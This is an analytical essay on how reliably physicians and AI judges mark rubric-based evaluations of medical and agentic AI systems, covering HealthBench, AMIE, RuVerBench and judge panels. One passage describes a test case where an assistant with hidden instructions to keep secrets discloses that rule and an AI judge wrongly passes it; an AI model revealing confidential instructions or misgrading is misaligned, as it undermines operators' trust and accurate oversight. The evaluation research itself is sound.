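OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 to test answers to clinicians' own questions. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed 15,079 conversations to 525 tasks from 50 countries and 26 specialties. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each task, and the published score adjusts for reply length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Without this adjustment, longer replies can earn extra points.

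The other main change is adjudication. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) mentions several levels of physician scoring, and *MDIA* mentions adjudication by specialists. This probably removes criteria that only one doctor would defend. But readers can't tell from an agreed rubric how often the doctors disagreed beforehand, or whether other specialists would have chosen the same criteria. The intensive-care examiners created a similar problem by conferring before they marked the Hot Case.

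With fairly little extra work, OpenAI could measure how often physicians agree in their marking. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics. If a second physician independently reviewed 1% of those responses, about 7,000 would be marked twice.

### How often two doctors agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians. Each mark records whether one AI answer met one of 34 criteria. The marks covered 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, and 94.1% of these pairs had exactly two marks. The physicians marked "met" 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

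To find out where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas modelled each mark as an overall average plus an effect for the physician, an effect for the criterion and a residual:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Doctors varied little in how strictly they marked. The physician component of the variance was 0.0043, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.066, so a doctor one standard deviation stricter than average would mark roughly 69% of answers as "met" instead of 76%. Removing the marks of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the rate of splits by only 0.06 percentage points.

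Doctors agreed no better when judging answers in their own specialty. This was a weak test, though, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each doctor's specialty from the conversations that doctor had marked.

Criteria that called for a value judgment produced somewhat more disagreement between doctors than factual ones, but the wording of the criteria and the length of the answer together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. A model trained on the full text of the conversation, answer and criterion predicted disagreement no better than guessing. A tester therefore can't yet identify the doubtful answers in advance and send only those to a second doctor.

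### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as disagreement over particular cases, which combines doctors' differing reactions to an answer with luck. They liken it to case specificity and call it "strikingly consistent" with Norman and colleagues' finding that about 80% of error came from differences between questions within a case. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because case specificity concerns candidates, whereas the doctors in HealthBench are raters.

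The residual includes differences between answers as well as disagreement between doctors, because the model has no term for the individual answer. It could therefore be large even if doctors never disagreed. For example, if two doctors both mark answer A as meeting a criterion and answer B as failing it, they agree completely, but the difference between A and B still goes into the residual.

Cohen's kappa measures the agreement more directly. Borgohain and Mariathas don't calculate it, but a rough value follows from their figures. They estimate that two doctors marking the same answer on the same criterion differ 22.0% of the time. With 77% of marks being "met":

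- observed agreement = 1 − 0.22 = 0.78
- chance agreement = 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646
- kappa = (0.78 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.38

The residual can be split into two parts using the same figures. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance between doctors judging the same thing is half the rate at which they differ, or 0.11. Severity accounts for 0.0043 of this, which leaves about 0.106 for other disagreement and chance. The remaining 0.042 of the residual must come from differences between answers that the doctors agreed about.

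| Source | Published share | Recalculated share |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Physician severity | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Differences between answers that doctors agree on | Not separated | about 23% |
| Other disagreement and luck | Not separated | about 59% |

Disagreement is still the largest component, as Borgohain and Mariathas say, but more than a quarter of their residual is something else. On the other hand, the kappa of 0.38 partly reflects the doctors' agreement that some criteria are easier to meet than others. Within a typical criterion, the comparable figure is only 23 / (23 + 2.4 + 59), or about 0.28.

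A single doctor's mark on a single criterion is therefore weak evidence. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the reliability from 0.38 to 0.80 would require averaging seven doctors' marks. Correcting for how severely each doctor marks would hardly help, because differences in severity make up only about 4% of the disagreement.

An average over thousands of answers is much more trustworthy, since most of these disagreements cancel out. But a preference that examiners share for one system's style would not cancel out. Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the system that wrote the answer, so it can't detect such a preference or estimate how reliably the marks rank systems.

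No doctor marked the same answer twice, so it is unclear how much of the 59% is inconsistency that a doctor might correct on a second look and how much is lasting difference of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas make repeat marking their top priority for future research, which seems right.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Separate groups of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved. Some lacked information that the user could have supplied, or were ambiguously worded. Others gave enough information, but the medical answer was itself uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the rates of splits:

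| Kind of conversation | Combinations marked | Doctors split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing or ambiguous information more than doubled the odds that doctors disagreed, while true medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. In a second set of labels, doctors also disagreed more often when the conversation gave too little context (35.3% of combinations) than when it gave enough (25.8%).

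This is plausible. When a patient leaves out an important fact, one doctor may want the model to ask about it, while another may accept general advice. But both can agree that a good reply should acknowledge when medical knowledge is uncertain.

But raw rates of disagreement depend on how many answers pass. If kappa were 0.38 for both kinds of conversation, doctors would disagree 13% of the time where 88% of marks were "met" and 28% of the time where 66% were. A difference in pass rates could therefore produce the whole gap, even if the doctors were equally good at judging both kinds. Borgohain and Mariathas compare the raw rates, so their result doesn't rule this out. The labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

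Even so, a scenario writer can easily decide in advance which facts are available and whether the candidate should ask for the missing ones, then put that decision into the rubric. OSCE writers already do this when they script what an actor may reveal only if asked.

### AMIE's video consultations

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted the OSCE to test AMIE, a Google system that talks to patients and watches them by video. Fifteen professional actors played patients in 100 scenarios. They performed each scenario once with AMIE by video, once with AMIE by text chat, and once with one of ten primary care doctors by video. Twenty other primary care doctors marked the recordings, transcripts and written conclusions.

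Each scenario had its own 20-point rubric. In one scenario, a 38-year-old woman has had a dull ache in her upper stomach for a week and has been taking ibuprofen almost daily for her knee. Its rubric has 18 criteria, and the evaluator could mark each as fully, partly or not met. Asking about her medication is worth one point, and recognising that she probably has gastritis is worth two.

| Share of rubric points | AMIE by video | Doctors by video |
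|---|---|---|
| History taking | 86% | 78% |
| Perception and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 90% | 76% |
| Treatment plan | 79% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 68% |
| Overall | 83% | 68% |

If the other rubrics give each area the same weight as the gastritis rubric does, perception and examination account for about 5 points of AMIE's 15-point lead over the doctors. Some criteria in this area are hard to mark fairly. One gives a point for noting that the patient is not in severe distress. A doctor who notices this will probably earn the point only by mentioning it, aloud or in the questionnaire that followed each consultation. AMIE completed the questionnaire by writing several drafts and combining them, so some of its advantage may come from fuller documentation rather than better observation.

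The result also depended on who did the rating. The clinical evaluators rated AMIE above the doctors for fostering a relationship with the patient (80% to 69%). The actors, who had taken part in the conversations, more often credited the doctors with building a partnership (74% to 66%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

The same evaluator marked all three versions of a scenario. This is a good design for comparing systems, because the evaluator's severity cancels out of the differences between scores. But a liking or dislike for AMIE's manner would still affect the comparison. Nagda and colleagues didn't tell the evaluators who had conducted each consultation, and asked the doctors to keep their cameras off because AMIE has no face. Many evaluators could probably still recognise AMIE by its synthetic voice.

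Each consultation had only one evaluator, so there is no way to calculate how well the evaluators agreed. A second evaluator could still mark some of the recordings, as happened at Keele.

### How many doctors are ten doctors?

Nagda and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the 100 scenarios. The intervals therefore reflect the chance that other scenarios would have given a different result, but they don't fully account for the choice of doctors. Each of the ten doctors held ten consultations on average, and ten consultations with one doctor provide less information about doctors in general than one consultation with each of ten doctors.

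The usual correction multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where n is the number of consultations per doctor and ρ is the correlation between one doctor's scores in different consultations. At 0.2, a typical value in clinical examinations, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8 times as large, so the confidence interval for the doctors should be about 1.7 times as wide.

The 15-point gap in overall scores would easily withstand this, but the gap in diagnosis might not. AMIE's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 91% of scenarios and the doctors' in 77%, but the adjusted p-value was 0.039, close to the usual cutoff of 0.05.

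The choice of evaluators raises the same issue on a smaller scale, since each evaluator marked five scenarios on average. If some evaluators consistently favoured AMIE and others favoured the doctors, the differences between AMIE's marks and the doctors' marks would tend to shift in the same direction across the scenarios that each evaluator marked.

### The psychiatric intake study

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice in simulated interviews makes a model better at first appointments in psychiatry. They compared the trained model with the same model before this training, not with clinicians. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients in text conversations, and the same psychiatrist played a given patient for both models. Another 15 psychiatrists marked the transcripts.

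The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs of consultations, or 76.7% (95% confidence interval 64.0% to 86.6%). On a set of clinical skills adapted from PACES, the British physicians' examination, it averaged 3.04 out of 5, where 3 means "satisfactory", and the untrained model averaged 2.32.

| | AMIE by video | Psychiatric intake |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 100 | 60 |
| Consultations | 300 | 120 |
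| Evaluators | 20 | 15 |
| Evaluators per consultation | 1 | 1 |
| Same evaluator for the whole scenario | Yes | No |
| Agreement on marks | Can't be estimated | Can't be estimated |
| Resampled for confidence intervals | Scenarios | Scenario pairs |

Different psychiatrists marked the two transcripts in each pair, so differences in how harshly they marked did not cancel out. If psychiatrists were assigned effectively at random, these differences added noise without favouring either model. Such noise tends to hide real differences, so it isn't a reason to doubt the trained model's lead.

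Length is a bigger concern. The trained model took a median of 60 turns and the untrained one 8, so the psychiatrists could have rewarded transcripts for looking thorough. However, Schmidgall and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.18) between the difference in length and the difference in scores, and it was not statistically significant.

Before the trial, three psychiatrists reviewed each of 128 draft scenarios against eight requirements, such as realism and the absence of harmful content. The study reports an agreement figure of 0.93 for these reviews, but this does not show how well the psychiatrists would agree about a consultation.

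Schmidgall and colleagues measured the reviewers' agreement, 0.93, with Gwet's AC1 rather than kappa. AC1 is designed for cases where nearly all marks are the same, and the pass rate in these reviews was 96.2%. At that rate, chance agreement is 2 × 0.962 × 0.038, or about 7%, under AC1 and 0.962² + 0.038², or about 93%, under kappa. If 96.2% is the share of individual reviews that were positive, an AC1 of 0.93 corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.1. Reviewers rarely objected, and when one did, another reviewer would have shared the objection perhaps one time in seven.

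The lack of double marking also makes it hard to interpret the study's check of its AI judge. The judge's scores for the human-played consultations correlated at 0.57 to 0.58 with the psychiatrists' scores for the same transcripts. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must come from inconsistency in the psychiatrists' own marking. If a single psychiatrist's score had a reliability of 0.5, for example, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71.

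### Matching doctors and meeting a standard

Both studies compare averages. A certificate would have to show that a system reaches a fixed standard, and a comparison with doctors can't show this unless we know how the doctors perform against that standard.

The ten doctors averaged 68% on AMIE's rubrics. A system that matched them would fail if a regulator set the pass mark at 70%, but pass if it were 65%. The doctors were all board-certified, which might suggest that 70% is too high, but their average may understate what they can do because they were working with their cameras off and with an unfamiliar rubric.

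HealthBench shows that a human baseline can be misleading. According to Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13, while those who could use models from April 2025 scored 0.48, almost the same as the models alone. A system could double the unaided physicians' score and still miss nearly three-quarters of the available points. OpenAI cautioned that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

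For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI gave the doctors unlimited time and web access, and reported that its model still did better, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. This comparison is fairer, but it doesn't establish what score is good enough.

Scenario difficulty and examiner severity also matter less when comparing candidates than when judging one against a fixed pass mark, because they affect every candidate's score. With harder scenarios and stricter examiners, AMIE's score of 83% would fall, but its lead of 15 points might stay much the same.

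AMIE faced 100 scenarios, several times as many as any candidate in a national clinical examination, and the 95% confidence interval for its overall score runs only from 81% to 86%. A shortage of scenarios is therefore not the main obstacle to judging its competence. If these scenarios and evaluators were typical, its score would be clearly above a pass mark of 70%. AMIE could still fail if the standard also limited particular mistakes. The evaluators judged that AMIE avoided inappropriate treatments in 90% of consultations and the doctors in 82%. AMIE did at least as well as the doctors, but both would probably fail a standard that allowed such a mistake in only 5% of consultations.

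The psychiatric model is a starker example. In 256 simulated conversations designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, an AI judge found that the trained model failed to send patients to urgent care when needed in 12.9% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the untrained one. Despite this large improvement, Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that the model isn't ready to work without supervision.

A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that two candidates are equally good. The actors' ratings for partnership, 66% for AMIE and 74% for the doctors, did not differ significantly, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that AMIE could be about 20 points worse. To show that a system is "on par", researchers have to state in advance how large a shortfall would be acceptable, and then show that the true shortfall is smaller.

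OpenAI has made one claim that refers to a standard. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*, the company says doctors rated 99.6% of ChatGPT for Clinicians' responses in a set of test conversations as safe and accurate. Failures this rare are difficult to measure with human raters. If the doctors overlooked half of the bad responses, the true failure rate would be 0.8% instead of 0.4%, and high agreement between them wouldn't rule this out. Testers could check for this by adding responses with known errors and counting how many the doctors catch.

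Researchers running studies like AMIE's could set a pass mark with little extra work. If evaluators also gave each consultation one overall grade, from clear fail to clear pass, researchers could use borderline regression, as the General Medical Council does for PLAB 2. The human doctors' consultations would help because they would supply more performances near the borderline than a strong AI system would on its own.

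## Tests of AI judges against criteria marked by people

Several research groups have checked how often AI judges mark a criterion the way people do. The usual test has four steps:

1. Researchers choose one output, such as a research report or the record of a coding agent's run, and one criterion from its rubric.
2. Two people independently mark the criterion as met or not met.
3. If they disagree, someone rechecks the evidence and decides the final mark.
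4. An AI judge marks the same criterion on the same output, and the researchers compare its mark with the final human one.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condensed example of an AI judge disagreeing with a human mark. A user asks a coding assistant to open a file and paste in a secret payment key. The assistant has hidden instructions not to reveal secrets and not to mention this rule. It refuses to paste the key, but tells the user about the rule. One criterion is that the assistant must not reveal its instructions. The AI judge marked this criterion as met because the assistant had protected the key, while the human mark was "not met".

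### Balanced accuracy

Raw agreement can be misleading when most criteria have the same mark. RuVerBench, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, includes 843 criteria for coding agents, of which the agents met 698. A judge that marked every criterion as met would be right 83% of the time but would miss every failure.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the met and unmet criteria:

balanced accuracy = (share of met criteria marked "met" + share of unmet criteria marked "not met") / 2

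A judge that marks every criterion as met is right on 100% of the met criteria and 0% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Unlike kappa, balanced accuracy doesn't change with the share of criteria that agents meet, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. In the ShellBench check by Koc and colleagues, the judge's balanced accuracy was 88% for all criteria and 84% for the safety criteria alone.

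A judge with good balanced accuracy can still be wrong about many of the failures it reports. Suppose a judge marks 89.4% of the met coding criteria and 89.4% of the unmet ones correctly. It would catch about 130 of the 145 unmet criteria but also wrongly fail about 74 of the 698 met ones, so over a third of its "not met" marks would be wrong.

### RuVerBench

RuVerBench has 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion. In 1,615 pairs, the output is a research report, with an average length of about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other 843 pairs use full records of an agent's messages and actions on coding tasks, which average 49,400 tokens. A hired team and an internal group each marked every pair and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81.

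This agreement is much higher than the kappa of about 0.38 for doctors marking HealthBench answers. Part of the reason is probably that Peng and colleagues first removed difficult criteria, which depended on personal preference, combined several conditions or lacked a fixed reference, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. About 6% of the original criteria were too ambiguous or impossible to verify. Rubrics in everyday use still contain such criteria, so judges may do worse on them than these scores suggest.

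The table gives balanced accuracy against the final human marks, averaged over four kinds of criteria in each field.

| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI judge | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Median of 18 AI judges | 90.0 | 79.3 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges were therefore about as accurate as people. For coding, though, the human average combines two groups with very different accuracy, and the best judge was much less accurate than the hired annotators. The typical AI judge was also much worse at coding than at research. These judges date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer models would probably score higher.

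The comparison slightly favours the people. Peng and colleagues rechecked a pair only when the two groups disagreed, so if both groups made the same mistake, it became the final mark. The people were then scored as correct, and an AI judge that marked the criterion correctly was scored as wrong.

For research reports, the judges were weakest on criteria about logic and facts. For coding, they were weakest on criteria about tool use and following rules, such as project conventions, because these require checking many actions across a long record. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose lowest coding score was for judging whether the agent had completed the requested task.

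The scores for each kind of criterion are rough. Only about 92 coding criteria concern tool use, and if agents failed these as often as coding criteria in general, they failed about 16. Misjudging one more of those 16 would lower a judge's score for tool use by three points.

Judges erred mainly by giving full credit for partial success or by requiring something the criterion did not. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict about coding and too lenient about research, so a judge's strictness on one kind of work may not predict its strictness on another.

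The three leading judges often made different errors. On average, the errors of two judges overlapped by 16.1% for research and 20.6% for coding, which Peng and colleagues call surprisingly low. If the overlap is the number of shared errors divided by the number of criteria that either judge got wrong, independent errors would overlap by only about 4% for research and 7% for coding, given how accurate these judges were. On that definition, the judges shared errors several times more often than they would by chance, although some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the human marks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that AI judges repeated another judging model's errors more often than they would if the errors were independent.

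### Marking several criteria at once

A tester can save money by giving the judge several criteria in one call, because the judge then reads the output only once. In RuVerBench, this had little consistent effect for research reports. Compared with marking one criterion per call, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

The losses were much larger for coding records. With two criteria per call, GLM-5.1 lost 5 points and Kimi K2.6 lost 20. Every judge lost points with four or five criteria per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 with five. It had scored only 80.8 on the full coding set, so a loss of that size would leave it no better than guessing.

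Some of this loss may come from judges formatting their answers badly. When Peng and colleagues could not read a judge's answer, they assigned a random mark, which would pull that judge's score towards 50.

A newer test suggests that marking many criteria together can work if the judge is an agent. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers marked each criterion and agreed 92.1% of the time (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the final marks. The agent judge, Gandalf, opens the tested agent's spreadsheets and slides and runs its own checks. It marks about half of a task's rubric in one session, typically about 50 criteria.

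With Gemini 3 Flash as its model, the AI judge Gandalf scored an F1 of 0.864. Dücker and colleagues count "not met" as the positive mark, so F1 measures how well a judge detects failures. If Gandalf missed as many failures as it wrongly reported, its balanced accuracy was about 90%. The strongest existing system scored 0.852 at five times the cost. With GPT-5.4 models, Gandalf's F1 was more than 0.12 higher than those of the existing systems, so the software around a judge's model can greatly affect its performance.

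To measure the effect of batching, a tester also needs to know how much a judge's marks change by chance. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, marking the whole rubric in one call instead of one criterion at a time changed 12% to 24% of the marks, depending on the judge. Repeating the same whole-rubric request changed 7% to 14%, so chance may explain more than half of the apparent effect of batching.

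### Voting by one judge

Another common strategy is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority mark. With three votes, the judges in RuVerBench gained 0.4 to 3.3 points on coding records and less than one point on research reports. More than five votes added little. The coding results are less certain because Peng and colleagues ran these experiments on a fifth of the benchmark, which would include only about 29 unmet coding criteria.

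If a judge marks a criterion correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that a majority of three is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.8, this is 0.90, so voting helps. With p = 0.3, it is 0.22, so voting makes the mark worse. The effect on the total score depends on how many criteria there are of each kind.

On coding records, GPT-OSS-120B was usually right on 80% of the criteria and usually wrong on the other 20%. Combining three votes raised its score by 0.6 points, but combining nine lowered it by 3.6, because with more votes it made its usual errors more consistently.

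Voting across repeated runs does little to improve a very stable judge. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's marks agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. Most of such a judge's errors will recur in every run, so finding them requires a comparison with human marks or some other source of evidence.

### Two AI judges without human marks

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark answers from three AI research systems to 65 questions, with 931 criteria in all. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of marks, with a kappa of 0.53. These answers had no human marks, so the comparison can't show which judge was more accurate.

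| System | Average score from Sonnet | Average score from Gemini | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.69 | 0.81 | 75.4% | 0.40 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.62 | 0.77 | 77.2% | 0.50 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.58 | 0.62 | 82.9% | 0.65 |

The judges agreed least on the strongest system. This may be partly because kappa tends to be lower when most marks are "met". If the average scores approximate the shares of criteria met, this effect accounts for about a third of the difference in kappa between the strongest and weakest systems. The rest comes from lower raw agreement. If the pattern holds more widely, judges may become less consistent as agents improve, unless the judges improve too.

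Sonnet and Gemini, the two AI judges, ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but they gave the same full ranking on only 15 of the 65 questions. Three systems can be ordered in six ways, so random rankings would match on about 11 questions. The overall ranking is more stable because averaging over many questions cancels much of the noise. Even so, the gap between the top two systems was statistically significant with Sonnet as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini (p = 0.219).

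### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

If judges disagree about a criterion, it may be unclear, and clearer wording might make the marks more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this in a preregistered study, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the results. (They recorded the plan in their own version-control system, not an outside registry.)

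Researchers broke each rubric into smaller criteria and identified those on which five AI judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrote these criteria and, as a control, an equal number chosen at random from the rest. The researchers then compared the judges' marks with each other and with existing human marks on three datasets, none of which involved agents.

The table shows the effect of rewriting the disputed criteria, with 95% confidence intervals. Agreement among the judges is given as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa and is a different statistic from the Cronbach's alpha used for OSCEs. Han and Kim measured agreement with people differently on each dataset, so the figures in the last column cannot be compared with one another.

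| Dataset | Change in agreement among AI judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench answers | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chat dialogues | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the rise in agreement among judges on news summaries was statistically significant. Rewriting the control criteria left agreement almost unchanged, so the rise was not a general effect of rewriting. But the judges' marks came no closer to the human marks.

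The likely explanation is that an unclear criterion has more than one reasonable reading. The rewriting model picks one without any information about which reading the human raters used, and the judges then follow it, so all five may be consistently wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a few human marks or the original instructions to decide what each should mean. This seems a sensible way to spend a small budget for human marking.

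The study doesn't rule out a small improvement in accuracy. It was also a weak test on HealthBench, because the rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the items.

AI judges can make errors even when a criterion is clearly worded. One HealthBench criterion fails any reply that asks the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply had broken this rule, but then marked the criterion as met. A tester who read only the explanation would have missed the error.

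### From single criteria to whole scores

The error rates from these tests can show how a judge's mistakes would affect an agent's average score. If every criterion has equal weight, the expected score is

expected score = false-pass rate + (2 × balanced accuracy − 1) × true score

where the false-pass rate is the share of unmet criteria that the judge marks as met. Suppose one agent truly meets 90% of criteria and another meets 70%. A judge that gets 89.4% of both met and unmet criteria right would give them about 82% and 66%. It would shrink the gap from 20 points to 16 but keep the order the same, and a tester who knew the error rates could correct the scores.

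This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for every agent. Suppose agent A truly meets 86% of criteria and agent B meets 90%. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of A's met criteria but 12% of B's, and wrongly passes 5% of unmet criteria for both, A will score 82% and B only 80%. More scenarios won't correct this ranking, because a bias toward A is the kind of error that sets the single-judge ceiling. The bias also can't be detected from a single balanced accuracy figure pooled over agents.

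When a run must meet every criterion to pass, the pass rate depends on how the judge's errors are distributed among runs. In ShellBench's human check, the judge marked as failed 16 of the 202 criteria that people had passed, or about 8%. Tasks have eight criteria on average, so if this error rate applied everywhere and errors were independent, a perfect agent would pass only about half of its runs. The best agent passed 62.5%, so either the errors are concentrated in fewer runs or the sample overstates how common they are. An overstatement is likely because the sample deliberately included extra failures. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that their check doesn't establish the accuracy of whole-task results.

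A few studies have directly compared AI judges' whole scores with people's. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures which values agents favour when two conflict, such as care and loyalty. Three psychologists independently marked 100 agent records, giving each criterion a score from 0 to 2. The AI judge gave the same mark as the psychologists on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When they disagreed, the judge most often gave a 2 where the psychologists gave a 1, so it sometimes gave full credit for partial success.

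The judge's total scores correlated at 0.91 with the average of the psychologists' scores. That average had a reliability of 0.86, so even a perfect judge could be expected to correlate with it at only about 0.93 (√0.86). Using three psychologists was worthwhile because a single psychologist's scores would have had a reliability of about 0.67, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

The judge and the psychologists also agreed on which value an agent favoured, or that neither clearly won, in 92 of the 100 records. But the result depended on how Dong and colleagues treated close scores. When they counted a clear winner in all but four records, agreement on the winner fell from 94.1% to 88.5%. A pass mark would create the same difficulty for agents that score close to it.

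*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that use mobile phones, reports that its judge agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria and 97.0% of task results across 100 records. Agreement can be higher for whole tasks because several errors may fall in the same task, and because an error on one criterion may not change the result if the agent also failed another. However, only one person marked each record, and with three disagreements in 100 task results, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 8.5%.

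Researchers can also ask people whether the whole run succeeded, without having them mark each criterion. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students judged 931 records of mobile agents, with two to four students per record. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, a kappa of about 0.77. This design tests the AI judge's pass/fail results, but it can't show which criterion caused a wrong result.

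A proper test of both levels would require people to mark complete rubrics for several agents on the same tasks. RuVerBench has an average of only four criteria per coding task, too few to reconstruct most of the original results. Dücker and colleagues have complete rubrics but only one run of each task, with the tasks split between two models. Neither dataset can show whether a judge would rank agents correctly or pass the right ones.

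## Panels of AI judges: severity, version changes and the limit of a single judge

Comparing an AI judge's marks with human marks shows how often the judge is wrong. To find out whether its errors favour particular agents, a tester would need many human marks for every agent. Comparing AI judges with one another is much cheaper. It can measure how severe each judge is and how much judges differ in which agents they favour (the agent-by-judge effect), but it can't show which judge is right. The agent-by-judge effect limits how reliable a single judge can be.

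### Why AI judges can mark everything

AI judges can easily carry out a fully crossed trial, in which every judge marks every performance several times, but people rarely can. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges each mark 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, a total of 35,172 markings. At five minutes an essay, people would have needed about 2,900 hours, and they might have remembered some essays from an earlier round. The whole study, including 1,400 English essays and several extra checks, cost about $460.

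A repeated request to an AI judge may return a stored answer instead of a new judgment. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeats were at first exact copies, because the service that passed requests to the models was reusing earlier answers. A tester who missed this would conclude that AI judges are perfectly consistent.

### How high the ceilings are

Anand collected about 350,000 marks on 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). The systems answered questions from three public sets of chat questions (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a fourth set, which Anand chose because systems' answers to it varied widely in quality. Nine AI judges each marked every answer three times, giving it an overall mark from 0 to 5.

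Few testers would use all nine judges, because one was deliberately weak, one was outdated, and one was a copy of another judge, accessed through a different provider. Anand therefore treats the six current judges as the main panel. The numbers of judges below are based on 30 questions and three marks from each judge on each answer.

| Question set | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.80 | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80 |
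|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Chosen questions | 0.75 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |

The estimated ceiling for MT-Bench with current judges is 0.798 before rounding, so a single judge would fall just short of 0.80 no matter how many questions were used. The 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ceiling could be above or below 0.80.

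The requirement of 25 judges comes mostly from using only 30 questions. On MT-Bench, the variance between systems was 0.044, so a G of 0.80 allows an error variance of 0.011. The system-by-question variance was 0.286, which averages down to 0.0095 over 30 questions and leaves only about 0.0015 for error from the judges. With MT-Bench's full 80 questions, the 0.0095 drops to 0.0036, and about five of the same judges would be enough. Anand advises testers who have a modest number of questions to add judges before adding more questions, but 30 seems too few for that advice to apply to MT-Bench.

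The ceiling also depends on what the test is meant to compare. On MT-Bench, more than half of the variance between systems came from the prompt configurations, so the nine-judge ceiling falls from 0.60 to 0.40 when the aim is to compare models. A certificate for an agent would similarly have to state whether it covers a model or one particular setup.

Single human raters have a ceiling too. For a set of news summaries, Anand compared the system-by-rater variance with the variance from real differences between systems. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges (a ceiling of about 0.93 to 0.88), 0.34 for experts (about 0.75) and 0.67 for crowd workers (about 0.60). These figures cover only one quality of one kind of text, but they suggest that replacing the AI judge with a single expert wouldn't remove the ceiling.

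A more reliable panel isn't necessarily much more accurate. On the same summaries, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

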